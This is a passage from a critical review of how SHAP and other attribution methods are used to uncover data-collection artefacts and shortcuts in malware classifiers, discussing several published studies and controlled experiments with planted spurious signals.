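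The first dataset contained 700 malicious programs and 699 benign ones, including Microsoft Word and Google Chrome. The classifier was 100% accurate. The explanations of individual files listed each feature's value next to its attribution, and they showed that every benign test sample had a value of zero for all the file and registry events. This was implausible for programs such as Word, which routinely open files. A bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values ranked these events highest but did not show their values, so it could easily be mistaken for a sign that the classifier had learned to distinguish programs by their behaviour.

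Gwak and colleagues traced the zeros to lost logs. Windows had generated events faster than the logging software could save them, so new entries overwrote old ones. The team changed how they stored the logs, recorded only the target program and any processes started after it, and collected the benign logs again. The classifier then reached 99.6% accuracy using its 11 most important features.

That score may still partly reflect artefacts. The malware had run in a virtual machine and the benign programs on ordinary computers. Gwak and colleagues also describe re-collecting only the benign logs, so the new recording method may have introduced another difference between the classes.

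Gwak and colleagues' second dataset consisted of 148 malicious and 148 benign scripts for PowerShell, a Windows command language. Accuracy was again 100%, and SHAP ranked four types of file event highest. The average counts of these events differed greatly between the classes until they recorded all the scripts in the same environment.

| Event | First collection, benign | First collection, malicious | Same environment, benign | Same environment, malicious |
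|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query extended file attributes | 78.9 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| File-system control request | 235 | 23.4 | 34.7 | 35.6 |
| Query file security | 293 | 31.8 | 46.4 | 48.2 |
| Create a file name | 244 | 33.2 | 51.9 | 151 |

Three of the four differences almost disappeared. To prevent the classifier from learning the quirks of one machine, they then recorded both classes in several environments, and accuracy fell to 85%. This is unusually good evidence of an artefact, because they corrected the suspected fault and measured the effect.

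Gwak and colleagues found another artefact by examining the logs, without using SHAP. File paths in the malware logs contained "HarddiskVolume2", while those in the benign logs contained "HarddiskVolume3", because the logs came from different machines. The researchers removed the file paths before training.

Gwak and colleagues also used SHAP to look for labelling errors. One script labelled malicious only printed a sentence, and another cleared the system's event logs, which administrators also do. They removed such ambiguous scripts. Removing these examples is defensible, but reviewing only misclassified files and deleting the doubtful ones tends to raise measured accuracy even if the classifier has not improved.

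### Headers and padding in Windows files

Several years earlier, Coull and Gardner (2019) had applied SHAP to the raw bytes of Windows programs in *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification*, but they did not treat what they found as artefacts. They trained three neural networks on up to 15.6 million files, using the first 100 kilobytes of each. They used GradientSHAP, which averages a network's gradients between the file being explained and randomly chosen background files. They applied it to six files from the NotPetya, WannaCry and BadRabbit ransomware families and used a disassembler to interpret the highlighted bytes.

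In a WannaCry file, a checksum of zero counted towards "malicious" in two of the networks. Another important feature was the absence of the directory entry that signed programs have. In several files, the strongest evidence for "benign" was in or near the Rich header. This was puzzling because the header's contents are encrypted and look almost random. Coull and Gardner suggested that the networks detected the header's presence from a string that follows it. Only Microsoft's linker adds this header, and a fair amount of malware is built with other tools, such as Delphi.

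Coull and Gardner were impressed that the networks had apparently discovered a feature that experts often construct by hand. But the Rich header's value for detecting malware depends on which tools developers use to build malicious and benign programs. SHAP identified the important bytes, while the explanation involving Microsoft's linker was Coull and Gardner's own hypothesis.

Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, took a less favourable view of similar networks. They examined Coull and Gardner's design and MalConv, both already trained on EMBER. They decided in advance that certain parts of a file should not matter, including slack bytes, the unused space compilers leave between sections. They used integrated gradients, with an empty file as the baseline, to measure how much of the attribution fell on each part.

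| Network and files | Share on slack bytes | Share on the code section |
|---|---|---|
| MalConv, benign | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| MalConv, malicious | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| Coull and Gardner's design, benign | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Coull and Gardner's design, malicious | 0.11 | 0.55 |

The test included 210 malicious files from seven categories and 210 benign files. The benign files all came from the system folder of one fresh Windows 11 installation, so most were published by Microsoft and probably built with the same tools. The higher share for benign files may therefore reflect how Microsoft lays out its system files, and may not hold for benign software in general. The networks were trained on EMBER rather than these 420 files, so the test cannot establish whether slack bytes separated the classes in the training data.

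Perasso and colleagues squared the attributions before adding them up, so the shares do not show whether the slack bytes counted towards "benign" or "malicious". Because the baseline is empty, a slack byte's attribution compares it with no byte at all, and could partly reflect the file's length or layout. The figures are a reason to investigate slack bytes further, but they do not establish that the networks learned an artefact from them.

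### Compilers and certificates

In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) varied the dataset to see how a classifier's leading features would change. They used about 50,700 Windows files with 56,526 features. Their explanation tool, TRUSTEE, trains a small decision tree to imitate the classifier and measures how important each feature is in that tree. It does not compute Shapley values.

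Mohammed and Zhang used six datasets, each with 4,396 packed malicious files and about as many benign files. The benign files were all unpacked in one dataset, all packed in another, and mixed in the remaining four. They trained a neural network called TabNet five times on each dataset, then worked with security experts to find the leading features in the original files.

When all the benign files were unpacked, the most important feature in four of the five runs was the string "QQSV", which occurred in 3,018 benign files but fewer than 400 malicious ones. The string was actually four common processor instructions whose byte values match those letters. The files that contained it also had Rich headers, so the experts attributed the pattern to Microsoft's compiler. The classifier could therefore distinguish many benign files by a compiler trace that packing had removed from the malware.

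Once some of the benign files were packed, fragments of digital certificates became the leading features. In the dataset where 80% of the benign files were packed, one such fragment occurred in 2,889 benign files and only 155 malicious ones. Certificate fragments remained among the most important features when every file was packed, so removing the difference in packing left the classifier with another difference between the classes.

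Mohammed and Zhang conclude that 85% to 90% of the important features did not reflect malicious behaviour. That figure depends heavily on their definitions. They counted the instruction sequence behind "QQSV" as a compiler artefact but treated other short instruction sequences as signs of behaviour, although compilers also influence those. Whether certificates are artefacts is also debatable, because malware is signed less often than legitimate software in the real world too, not only in the dataset. Coull and Gardner counted a missing signature among the meaningful features their networks had learned.

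Two further results need caution. Mohammed and Zhang report that XGBoost relied on the same kinds of features as TabNet, but part of this comparison may be a copying error. For the dataset with only unpacked benign files, the leading features and importance scores listed for the two classifiers are identical to three decimal places in all five runs, and two different classifiers are very unlikely to produce such a match. On EMBER, a single feature had an importance of 1.0 in two of three runs, which means that the imitation tree tested only that feature. The tree was probably too simple, since an XGBoost classifier with 500 trees is unlikely to have used only one feature.

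### Files turned into images

Some classifiers treat a program as a greyscale picture, with each byte as a pixel. For his Delft bachelor's thesis, *An analysis of different xAI methods for explaining malware image classifications*, de Jonge (2026) trained a neural network to sort such images into 14 classes, 12 malicious and two benign. The network was 99.93% accurate. He compared SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients inside the network to locate important regions, and matched the highlighted regions to the named sections of each file. His version of SHAP filled in missing regions from the surrounding pixels, so its value function differed from the two usual ones.

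All three methods gave high importance to the .rdata, .data and .eh_frame sections of Windows files. The first two hold program data, such as text and constants, which can plausibly differ between malware families. The third holds exception-handling information generated by the compiler. De Jonge suspected that the network was using it to recognise compilers and so narrow down the possible families.

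To check the highlighted sections, he blacked them out and ran the classifier again. Hiding the section that SHAP ranked highest for each family reduced accuracy to 62.92%, a larger drop than hiding the top section from either of the other methods caused. Hiding the top three sections reduced accuracy below 50% with every method. This supports the rankings as a whole, but the top sections varied by family, so the test does not isolate the effect of .eh_frame.

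The dataset is also a concern. It was private and contained "neutered" samples, altered so that they no longer worked as malware. All its Windows files together had only 11 different sections, whereas real malware often has unusual ones, such as UPX0. This uniformity suggests that the samples may have come from a small set of tools, in which case the role of .eh_frame could be a result of how the dataset was prepared.

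In *The Road Less Traveled*, Brosolo, P and Conti (2025) studied how packing affects image classifiers. Their network sorted malware into 15 families with an F1 score of 87.8%. On test files packed with UPX, the score fell to 35.7%. They could pack only about a quarter of the files and none from four of the families, so the two scores come from different mixtures of malware. Adding packed versions of some files to the training data raised the score on packed files to 51.1%.

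Before packing, SHAP and the other explanation methods often highlighted the header at the top of the image. After packing, the highlighted area tended to move to the bottom. Brosolo and colleagues' explanation is that UPX changes much of the header and the sections but copies any data appended to the end of the file unchanged. The attributions help explain why packing harms the classifier, but they do not expose a data-collection artefact. Brosolo and colleagues use "artifact" to mean a distinctive pattern that might serve as the signature of a malware family.

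Brosolo and colleagues' dataset may contain a collection artefact that they did not discuss. All 275 files in the Inject family came from archives uploaded in 2017, all 465 Vtflooder files came from 2015, and 2,984 of the 3,043 Nimnul files came from 2021. If older and newer files have different headers, the network could use age to tell some of these families apart. The researchers took the header's importance as reassurance because human analysts also look there. But a header contains both traces of a file's age and information about what the program needs to run, and highlighting the header does not show which of these the network used.

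### SHAP plots as reassurance

Mohseni and colleagues observe that SHAP attributions often serve as de facto evidence that a classifier has learned the right thing. For example, in *A hybrid CNN-GRU model with XAI-Driven interpretability using LIME and SHAP*, Vuran Sarı and Acı (2025) classified Windows programs by the functions and libraries they import, along with properties such as file size and whether they have a digital signature. An XGBoost classifier was 99.81% accurate. They present SHAP and LIME plots of their classifiers and conclude that using both methods makes the model more trustworthy.

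The way they prepared the data casts doubt on the score. They began with 1,000 malicious and 1,000 benign files, copied files at random until they had 8,000, and only then divided them into training and test sets. Each original therefore appeared four times on average, and with a random 80/20 split, about 96% of test files would have had an identical copy in the training set. A classifier could score very well by memorising files. SHAP plots would not reveal this, because they show which features a classifier uses, not whether the test files were also in the training set.

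Another possible problem is that the classifier learned that the benign files were mostly 64-bit programs built with Microsoft's tools. One of the leading features in the plots was RtlVirtualUnwind, a Windows function imported by 76% of the benign test files but only 3.4% of the malicious ones. Vuran Sarı and Acı describe it as a function that malware can use to check exceptions. But it supports exception handling in 64-bit programs, and Microsoft's compiler can add it automatically. Two other leading functions, RtlCaptureContext and RtlLookupFunctionEntry, have related uses.

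Vuran Sarı and Acı noticed that the function was far more common in benign software. They took this as evidence that XGBoost had learned subtle combinations of features and did not check whether the two classes came from different kinds of software. It is also unclear how the plot relates to the classifier with the best score, 99.81%. That classifier's input was 300 principal components, each a mixture of many original features. SHAP would divide the classifier's output among the components, so a plot of named functions requires either a further conversion or a different version of the classifier.

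Their literature review mentions a 2025 Android study by Baghirov in which SHAP and LIME identified getDeviceId as a critical feature. Liu and colleagues' results show why such a finding is hard to interpret without knowing the dates of the malicious and benign apps.

### Who recognised the artefacts?

None of the explanation methods labelled a feature as an artefact. They produced rankings, weights or highlighted regions, and the researchers supplied the rest.

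| Study | Shapley values? | Suspected artefact | How the researchers recognised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | No | Age of apps | Google's documentation and comparisons between years |
| Gwak and colleagues | Yes | Lost logs and different machines | Implausible feature values and knowledge of how they recorded the logs |
| Perasso and colleagues | No | Slack bytes | Knowledge of the file format, applied in advance |
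| Mohammed and Zhang | No | Compiler and certificate traces | Inspection of bytes with security experts |
| de Jonge | Yes, alongside two other methods | Compiler-generated section | Knowledge of what the section contains |

The same was true of the play.google.com address in Drebin's weights, which is suspicious only to someone who knows that the benign apps came mainly from that store. Recognising an artefact often requires knowledge of how the data was collected, which is not in the feature table. For example, a reader cannot tell from a count of file events that the logging software discarded some of them.

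The cases also provide little evidence that Shapley values in particular were necessary. De Jonge's three methods largely identified the same sections as important. Gwak and colleagues acknowledge that a combination of other tools could have found some of the same faults, although they expect this to be less efficient for large datasets. In their PowerShell data, simply comparing the average counts for the two classes would have revealed a tenfold difference in file-system control requests. SHAP helped by directing their attention to four types of event among dozens.

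## Does an attribution explain the classifier, the dataset or malware itself?

An attribution describes how one classifier's output depends on its inputs. Analysts often take it to describe the dataset or malware as well, but these are separate subjects and need separate evidence. Three questions are easy to confuse:

- Which inputs change this classifier's output?
- Which inputs predict the label in this dataset?
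- Which properties make a file malicious?

### One feature, three answers

A rule that flags every app without the store's address flags 1,050 of the 11,000 apps in the invented collection, so its average output is 0.095. For each flagged app, interventional SHAP gives the missing address 0.905 and every other feature exactly 0. This explanation is complete and correct, even though the rule relies wholly on an artefact. The fault lies in the rule and the collection. It would be false to give a behavioural feature some of the credit, even though that explanation would look more reassuring.

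The three questions can have different answers for the same property.

| Property of an app | Changes the rule's output? | Predicts the label in the collection? | Makes the app malicious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No store address | Yes | Yes | No |
| No trace of the store elsewhere in the code | No | Yes | No |
| Code that steals contacts, found in one app | No | Hardly | Yes |

*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes auditing a model from using it to learn about the world. An auditor distrusts the model, checks it against outside knowledge and may care how it behaves on unrealistic inputs, whereas a scientist trusts the model enough to learn from it. The paper considers that trust reasonable only after several rounds of auditing.

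A classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss approximates P(Y | X), the probability of the label given the features. In a malware collection, that probability depends on how people gathered the files as well as on what the files do. Without further assumptions, a scientist can learn only associations from it.

Whether a property makes a file malicious is a causal question. A popular test of causation, cited in Bell and Wang's *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (2024), is whether changing one variable changes the other. Adding a store's address to spyware leaves it spyware, but removing the code that steals data may not. Interventional SHAP changes only the classifier's inputs, so its causal conclusions are about the classifier's score.

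### From reliance to failure

The usual diagnosis of an artefact is an argument in three steps:

1. The classifier relies on the feature.
2. The feature has no meaningful connection to malice.
3. The classifier will therefore fail on files where the feature no longer goes with the label.

An attribution is evidence only about whether the classifier relies on a feature, and an exact nonzero interventional value proves that it does. Whether the feature is connected to malice depends on facts about software and the people who write it. For example, when SHAP highlighted a zero checksum, Coull and Gardner used their knowledge of malware to judge that it is not inherently malicious but is useful because much malware has incorrect checksums.

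The predicted failure doesn't follow from the other two steps alone. The feature may stay linked to the label wherever people use the classifier, or the classifier may have enough other evidence to do without it. Suppose a missing address adds 0.9 to an app's log-odds of being malware, while behavioural features put nearly all malware above +5 and nearly all benign apps below −5. This classifier relies on an artefact, but losing the link would change almost none of its verdicts.

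How the address rule fails also depends on the new files. Suppose someone applies it to 10,000 benign and 1,000 malicious apps from a third-party market, where 5% of each class contain the address. The rule still catches 950 malicious apps, but it raises 9,500 false alarms. With the same number of apps from an official store, where 99% of each class contain the address, it raises only 100 false alarms but catches just 10 malicious apps. An analyst needs test results from files without the link, and a rough idea of how common such files will be once the classifier is in use.

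### Spurious for which purpose?

Whether a feature has a "meaningful connection" to the label depends partly on what the classifier is for. Arp and colleagues describe a network intrusion detector whose training attacks come mostly from one region of the network, so it may learn a range of IP addresses instead of general attack patterns. That would be a serious flaw in a general detector, but the same range could help an operator block an attack already under way. Arp and colleagues recommend defining the objective first and then checking whether the learned correlations fit it.

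Bell and Wang found that only 12 of 287 machine-learning papers used a causal definition of spurious correlation. Most of the others relied on one or more of four practical objections. The last column below applies each objection to a missing digital signature, which is common in Windows malware.

| Objection to a correlation | Papers | Does it apply to a missing signature? |
|---|---|---|
| It does not hold on new data | 126 | Not while malware authors seldom sign their files |
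| It is irrelevant to the task | 104 | Arguably, since a signature identifies a publisher and not a behaviour |
| It is socially or ethically harmful | 80 | Possibly, if small developers cannot afford certificates |
| A human would not use it | 53 | No, since analysts also check signatures |

Two researchers can therefore agree on every attribution and still disagree about whether the classifier has learned an artefact. Bell and Wang also point out that papers rarely specify which new data a correlation should hold on. No correlation holds in every possible dataset, so objecting that one fails on new data means little until someone specifies the data. Malware authors can also break a correlation deliberately. For example, a detector that depends on incorrect checksums may stop working once they notice, because checksums are easy to correct.

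### Dividing the loss instead of the output

Shapley values can also measure how useful features are for predicting the label. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance. It uses Shapley's formula with a different value function:

v(C) = E[ℓ(f_∅, Y)] − E[ℓ(f_C(X_C), Y)]

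Here Y is the label and ℓ is the loss, a measure of how wrong a prediction is. The term f_C(X_C) is the classifier's expected output when only the features in C are known, and f_∅ is its average output. The value of a coalition is how much its features reduce the average loss over the dataset. A feature's SAGE value is its Shapley value for the loss on each file, averaged over all files. Covert and colleagues' sampling method needed 100 to 10,000 times fewer runs of the model than explaining each file separately.

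The mean absolute SHAP value counts any effect on the output, whether it makes predictions better or worse. A SAGE value is positive if the feature reduces the loss and negative if it increases it. When Covert and colleagues shifted the month codes in a bank's marketing data by one, the month's SAGE value fell well below its value on the unaltered data.

Suppose a classifier for the invented collection uses only the store address and outputs the correct probabilities, 0.905 for apps without it and 0.005 for apps with it. The average cross-entropy loss is 0.440 bits without any features and 0.085 bits with the address. The address therefore has a SAGE value of 0.355 bits, which means it removes 81% of the uncertainty about the label. This high value is correct because the address does predict the label in that collection, but the value does not indicate that the address is an artefact.

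If the same classifier is tested on a collection where 99% of the malicious apps and 5% of the benign ones contain the address, the SAGE value falls to −1.58 bits. The classifier still uses the address in the same way, but this now makes its predictions worse.

SAGE can also describe the dataset. If the classifier is optimal and the loss is cross-entropy, v(C) equals I(Y; X_C), the mutual information between the label and the features in C. A feature's SAGE value is then a weighted average of the information it adds about the label when different sets of other features are already known. If the classifier is not optimal, the value only approximates this average.

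The connection with mutual information requires the conditional rule for missing features. Covert and colleagues' algorithm normally uses the interventional rule because it is easier to compute, and *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on a feature-importance package, calls this version marginal SAGE. Marginal SAGE assigns zero importance to features the classifier ignores.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) criticises conditional SAGE because, like conditional SHAP, it can credit features the classifier ignores. That matters less to a researcher studying the dataset, who may want to know that the linker version predicts the label even if the classifier ignores it. *Mate! Are You Really Aware?* (2021), which proposes a way to test the robustness of malware detectors, defines SAGE with the conditional rule, but anyone interpreting its SAGE values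 would need to check which rule the software used.

A high SAGE value also does not reliably identify features to remove. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen showing that satisfying Shapley's axioms does not make a score suitable for selecting features. For instance, if two features both reveal which app store an app came from, a classifier retrained without one of them may depend on the store just as much.

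### Making the artefact the label

Researchers can also train a classifier to predict a suspected artefact and then explain that classifier. *Trouble With Time* (Raff and Kapoor, 2026) does this with the compile timestamps in EMBER2024. A PE file's header gives a compile date, but malware authors falsify it to mislead investigators, and some ordinary build systems replace it so that repeated builds produce identical files.

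Raff and Kapoor first tried to predict when VirusTotal had received each file. Without the timestamp, their best model was wrong by 165 days on average, although all the test files had arrived within 12 weeks. They then turned to an easier task, which was to identify "obviously bad" timestamps. A timestamp counted as bad if it met any of these conditions:

- it was zero
- it was more than a day later than the file's first submission
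- it was before 1995, or in 2030 or later
- the same value, to the second, occurred at least 1,000 times in the data

By this rule, 48% of the malicious test files and 33% of the benign ones had bad timestamps. Raff and Kapoor removed the timestamp from the 2,568 features and trained an XGBoost classifier on 2.3 million files. Its AUC on about 540,000 test files was 0.994.

The removed information was still partly available. Joyce and colleagues' EMBER2024 features include the latest signing time and the difference between that time and the compile timestamp. For a signed file, subtracting the difference from the signing time recovers the timestamp. The difference alone is often enough to identify an unusual timestamp. If a file signed in 2024 has a timestamp of zero, meaning the start of 1970, the difference is about 54 years. If the timestamp is later than the signing time, the difference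 is negative.

Raff and Kapoor acknowledge that they kept related timing features because those features also contain other useful information. The difference between signing and compile times was first on their list of features whose average attributions differed most between malicious and benign files. The score of 0.994 therefore does not show how well a bad timestamp can be detected from the rest of a file. Retraining without either signing-time feature would be a better test.

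The classifier's log-odds were divided among its features using TreeSHAP, and the attributions were then summed within each feature family. The table lists the eight largest differences between the classes. A positive attribution raises the log-odds of "bad timestamp".

| Feature family | Benign mean | Malicious mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header | −0.678 | −0.015 | +0.662 |
| Sections | −0.458 | +0.114 | +0.571 |
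| Imports | −0.314 | +0.183 | +0.497 |
| Rich header | −0.339 | −0.081 | +0.258 |
| Strings | −0.119 | +0.048 | +0.166 |
| Digital signatures | +0.065 | −0.099 | −0.163 |
| Parsing warnings | −0.081 | +0.077 | +0.158 |
| Byte histogram | −0.116 | +0.005 | +0.120 |

Because SHAP values sum to the output, the differences for all the feature families add up to the gap between the classes' average scores, about 2.3 in log-odds. Some gap is expected, since bad timestamps are more common in malware. The family totals can also hide opposing effects. For example, the difference is −0.44 for the leading signature feature but +0.23 for the latest signing time.

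Raff and Kapoor suspect that the important features are traces of tools and build environments, because changing a timestamp requires no other change to a program. That cannot be true of the leading feature, which is calculated from the timestamp, but it is more plausible for the second, the size of the debug directory. Some build systems that replace the timestamp also add a marker to this directory, so one build setting could affect both.

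Large malware families may explain some of the other differences. Repeated values made up 88% of the bad timestamps in malicious test files and 51% in benign ones. Twelve families account for 34% of EMBER2024's malware, and Joyce and colleagues removed near-duplicates only within each week. If many files in a family share a timestamp, the classifier could learn to recognise the family from its sections and imports. The attributions would then reflect the make-up of the dataset more than anything general about falsified timestamps.

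### Does the correlation check support their conclusion?

Raff and Kapoor considered another explanation, that their classifier had mainly learned to tell malware from benign software. They correlated the scores of three of EMBER2024's original malware detectors with each feature family's attributions for bad timestamps, using all test files, benign files alone and malicious files alone. This gave nine rank correlations per family. The ranges were wide, but all except one included zero. They concluded that information about the malware label had not driven their result.

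The check cannot establish this. If a family's attributions only separated malware from benign files, they would correlate strongly with the malware scores over all files, but the correlation could be close to zero within each class, where the label is constant. A range that included zero would therefore be consistent with the explanation the check was meant to rule out. The nine figures also measure different relationships, so their range is not a confidence interval. With 270,000 files in each class, even a correlation of 0.01 would be about five standard errors from zero.

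Their AUCs within each class are better evidence, at 0.996 among benign files and 0.992 among malicious ones. A classifier given only the malware label would score 0.5 within each class and about 0.58 over all the test files. Their conclusion is therefore probably right, although the correlations do little to support it.

Raff and Kapoor also present the check as a test of whether the original detectors reflect the same timestamp signal. But neither a correlation between the scores nor the lack of one would prove whether a detector relies on timestamps. That would require explaining the detectors themselves or testing them with altered timestamps. A detector that used only the bad-timestamp rule would classify just 58% of the test files correctly.

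### Inputs and internal activations

Interventional SHAP values depend on the classifier only through its outputs, so two programs that give the same output for every input have the same values. This is true even if one program estimates a file's age and uses it to decide, while the other looks up the answer in a huge table. People often describe SHAP as revealing a model's reasoning, but in an input attribution "reasoning" can mean only how the output depends on the inputs.

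Other methods examine a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Coull and Gardner applied both approaches to the same networks. In the first layer, 96 filters each scanned the file in windows of 11 bytes. The strongest activations often came from text, such as the names of imported functions, or from common processor instructions. Some filters responded to a series of "push" instructions followed by a "call", which is how programs typically call a Windows function.

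Import names also appeared in the SHAP results, but the instruction sequences did not. The two results are compatible because a filter can respond strongly to a pattern that later layers discard or that has little effect on the final score. The SHAP results also cover only six ransomware files, and instructions might matter more in other malware.

Interpreting a single activation is difficult too. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a unit in an image network that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. They also report that changing a unit associated with a concept often does not affect the output in the way the concept would suggest. They conclude that analysing single units is hopeless. This objection does not apply directly to methods that look for patterns across many units.

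If a classifier relies on an artefact such as file age, SHAP might divide the credit among the linker version, the Rich header and several imports, without showing whether the network combines them into an estimate of age. The network's activations could in principle reveal this. If researchers could predict a file's age from the activations, they would know that the network preserves this information. To show that the network uses it, they would also have to alter the part of the activations that encodes age and see whether the malware score changed.

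## Can attributions reveal an artefact that nobody suspects?

Attributions are fairly good at confirming a suspected artefact if it is conspicuous, but there is much less evidence that they help people discover an unknown one. Most of the experiments used images or text. An analyst who suspects that a malware classifier uses an app store's address can look up that feature's attribution. Without that suspicion, the analyst has to notice the address among thousands of other features and realise that it is odd.

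Gwak and colleagues found a fault they had not suspected when SHAP led them to their lost event logs. But one success cannot show how often analysts miss such faults. To measure that, researchers plant an artefact in the training data, check that the classifier has learned it, and see whether the explanations reveal it.

### A controlled test on images

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues ran the main test of this kind in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They used hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they added a signal (a small hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class.

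They used a spurious score to verify that a network relied on a signal. They took images that lacked the signal and that the network did not assign to a chosen class, added the signal, and measured the share that the network then assigned to that class. A network counted as "spurious" if its score was above 0.85. A "normal" network had to score below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. A score this low means that adding the signal rarely makes the network switch to a particular class, but its output may still respond slightly.

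Adebayo and colleagues explained both kinds of network with plain gradients and three variants (SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation), each of which produces a heatmap of important pixels. They compared heatmaps using a similarity index and regard scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of average similarities over the three datasets. "Other methods" means plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, and the ideal heatmap highlights only the planted signal.

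| Heatmaps compared | Tag, other methods | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, other methods | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal: spurious network on images with the signal, and the ideal | 0.47–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Unknown signal: spurious and normal networks on images without the signal | 0.32–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 | 0.22–0.38 | 0.64–0.71 |
| False alarm: spurious and normal networks on images with the signal | 0.45–0.68 | 0.68–0.73 | 0.33–0.56 | 0.51–0.73 |
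| False alarm: normal network on images with the signal, and the ideal | 0.41–0.77 | 0.61–0.81 | Not reported | Not reported |

The methods could usually confirm a tag, but they also highlighted it in networks that did not depend on it. For plain gradients on the dog photographs, the normal networks' heatmaps matched the ideal better than the spurious networks' heatmaps (0.76 against 0.71). An analyst who saw the tag highlighted could not tell whether the network depended on it.

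The blur was hard to confirm even for someone looking for it, but this result is less certain than it looks from the table. Another table in the appendix, which appears to report the same comparison for the bone-age networks, gives similarities of 0.49 to 0.92 instead of 0.13 to 0.21. The paper does not explain the difference.

The unknown-signal comparison is meant to represent an analyst who has only images without the signal. High similarity means that the flawed network's heatmaps look normal. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably reveals an unknown signal, but the figures clearly support this only for guided backpropagation. For the other methods, similarity was weak on the paper's own scale, so the flawed and normal networks produced rather different heatmaps even on images without the signal.

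Interpreting that difference requires knowing how much the heatmaps of two normal networks differ when training starts from different random weights. If they differ just as much, the result gives no information about the tag. Even if they differ less, an analyst would need a trustworthy network for comparison and would still have to work out what caused the difference.

### Would people notice?

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to assess dog-breed classifiers, some of which relied on a planted signal. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Each participant saw either SmoothGrad heatmaps, the training images that most influenced a prediction, TCAV scores, or only the predictions. TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images. Participants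 rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were as follows.

| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Spurious, no warning | Spurious, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

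Without a warning, explanations lowered the median rating of the flawed classifiers from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, so participants became less confident but did not reject them. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the flawed classifiers; SmoothGrad heatmaps did not lead even warned participants to do so. Because TCAV can test only concepts that someone has chosen in advance, the participants who used it were closer to confirming an artefact than to discovering one.

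These results do not transfer directly to SHAP on malware features. Malware analysts usually explain files from the collection that contains the artefact, whereas the unknown-signal measure assumes images without it. SHAP can also attribute a prediction to a feature's absence, as it does for apps without the store address. Finally, features in a table often have names, so an analyst may be able to read "linker version" where a radiologist would have to interpret a bright patch.

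### Planted artefacts and SHAP

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues ran a similar test on SHAP and other attribution methods. They took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so that nothing in the original photographs predicted the label. They then altered every image in one of the new classes by adding a watermark or noise, or by changing its blur, brightness or hue. Any network that was nearly always right had to be using the alteration, and 70 of the 100 they trained were more than 95% accurate.

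Nearly all the attribution should therefore have fallen on the area that the alteration could affect. SHAP did best of five methods, but placed only 69% of its attribution there on average. The area covered 40% of the image, so a random heatmap would have placed about 40% there. SHAP was better at finding watermarks than other alterations, and large watermarks than small ones. Zhou and colleagues point out that people need these methods most for artefacts that are hard to see.

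In a further experiment, they kept each original label with probability r, so the birds themselves were informative again. If Shapley's formula divides the accuracy of a perfect classifier between the altered area and the rest of the image, the altered area's share is at least 1.5 − r, which is 70% for r = 0.8. As r rose, the share SHAP gave the altered area fell as expected for watermarks, but not for the other alterations. SHAP does not have to follow this rule exactly, because it divides a single output, not accuracy.

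Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, cast doubt even on SHAP's success with watermarks. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark. In the second, half of each class had one, and in the third, none did. The first group of networks learned the shortcut, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark did not predict the class.

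Clark and colleagues then measured how much importance the watermarked area received relative to the whole image. For Gradient SHAP, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 63% of the variation in this measure. In a comparison of the first two conditions, whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2%. The watermark received even more importance in networks trained without watermarks. The four other methods gave similar results.

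These attributions may still have been right about the networks. A network trained without watermarks can respond to a bright shape across the picture, and the AUC of those networks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images had a watermark. But an analyst who sees a watermark in a heatmap cannot conclude that the network learned it as a shortcut. The attributions also depended on how brightness was encoded. When Clark and colleagues reversed the scale, so that dark pixels had the high values, Gradient SHAP gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark.

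Whether attributions reveal an artefact depends heavily on its form, as tests on text show. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues planted invented words that determined the label, either alone or in pairs. Their classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate on texts where only these words predicted the label, while classifiers trained without the words scored 50%. They tested LIME, which resembles KernelSHAP, but not SHAP itself. With 3,000 altered copies of each text, LIME ranked a single planted word first in 98% to 100% of cases. When the label depended on a pair of words, 59% to 88% of the top two words were the planted ones. For integrated gradients, changing the baseline could raise the success rate on a single word from 29% to 71%.

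A word that always determines the label is an unusually strong shortcut, so *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) introduced a dataset with less extreme shortcuts.

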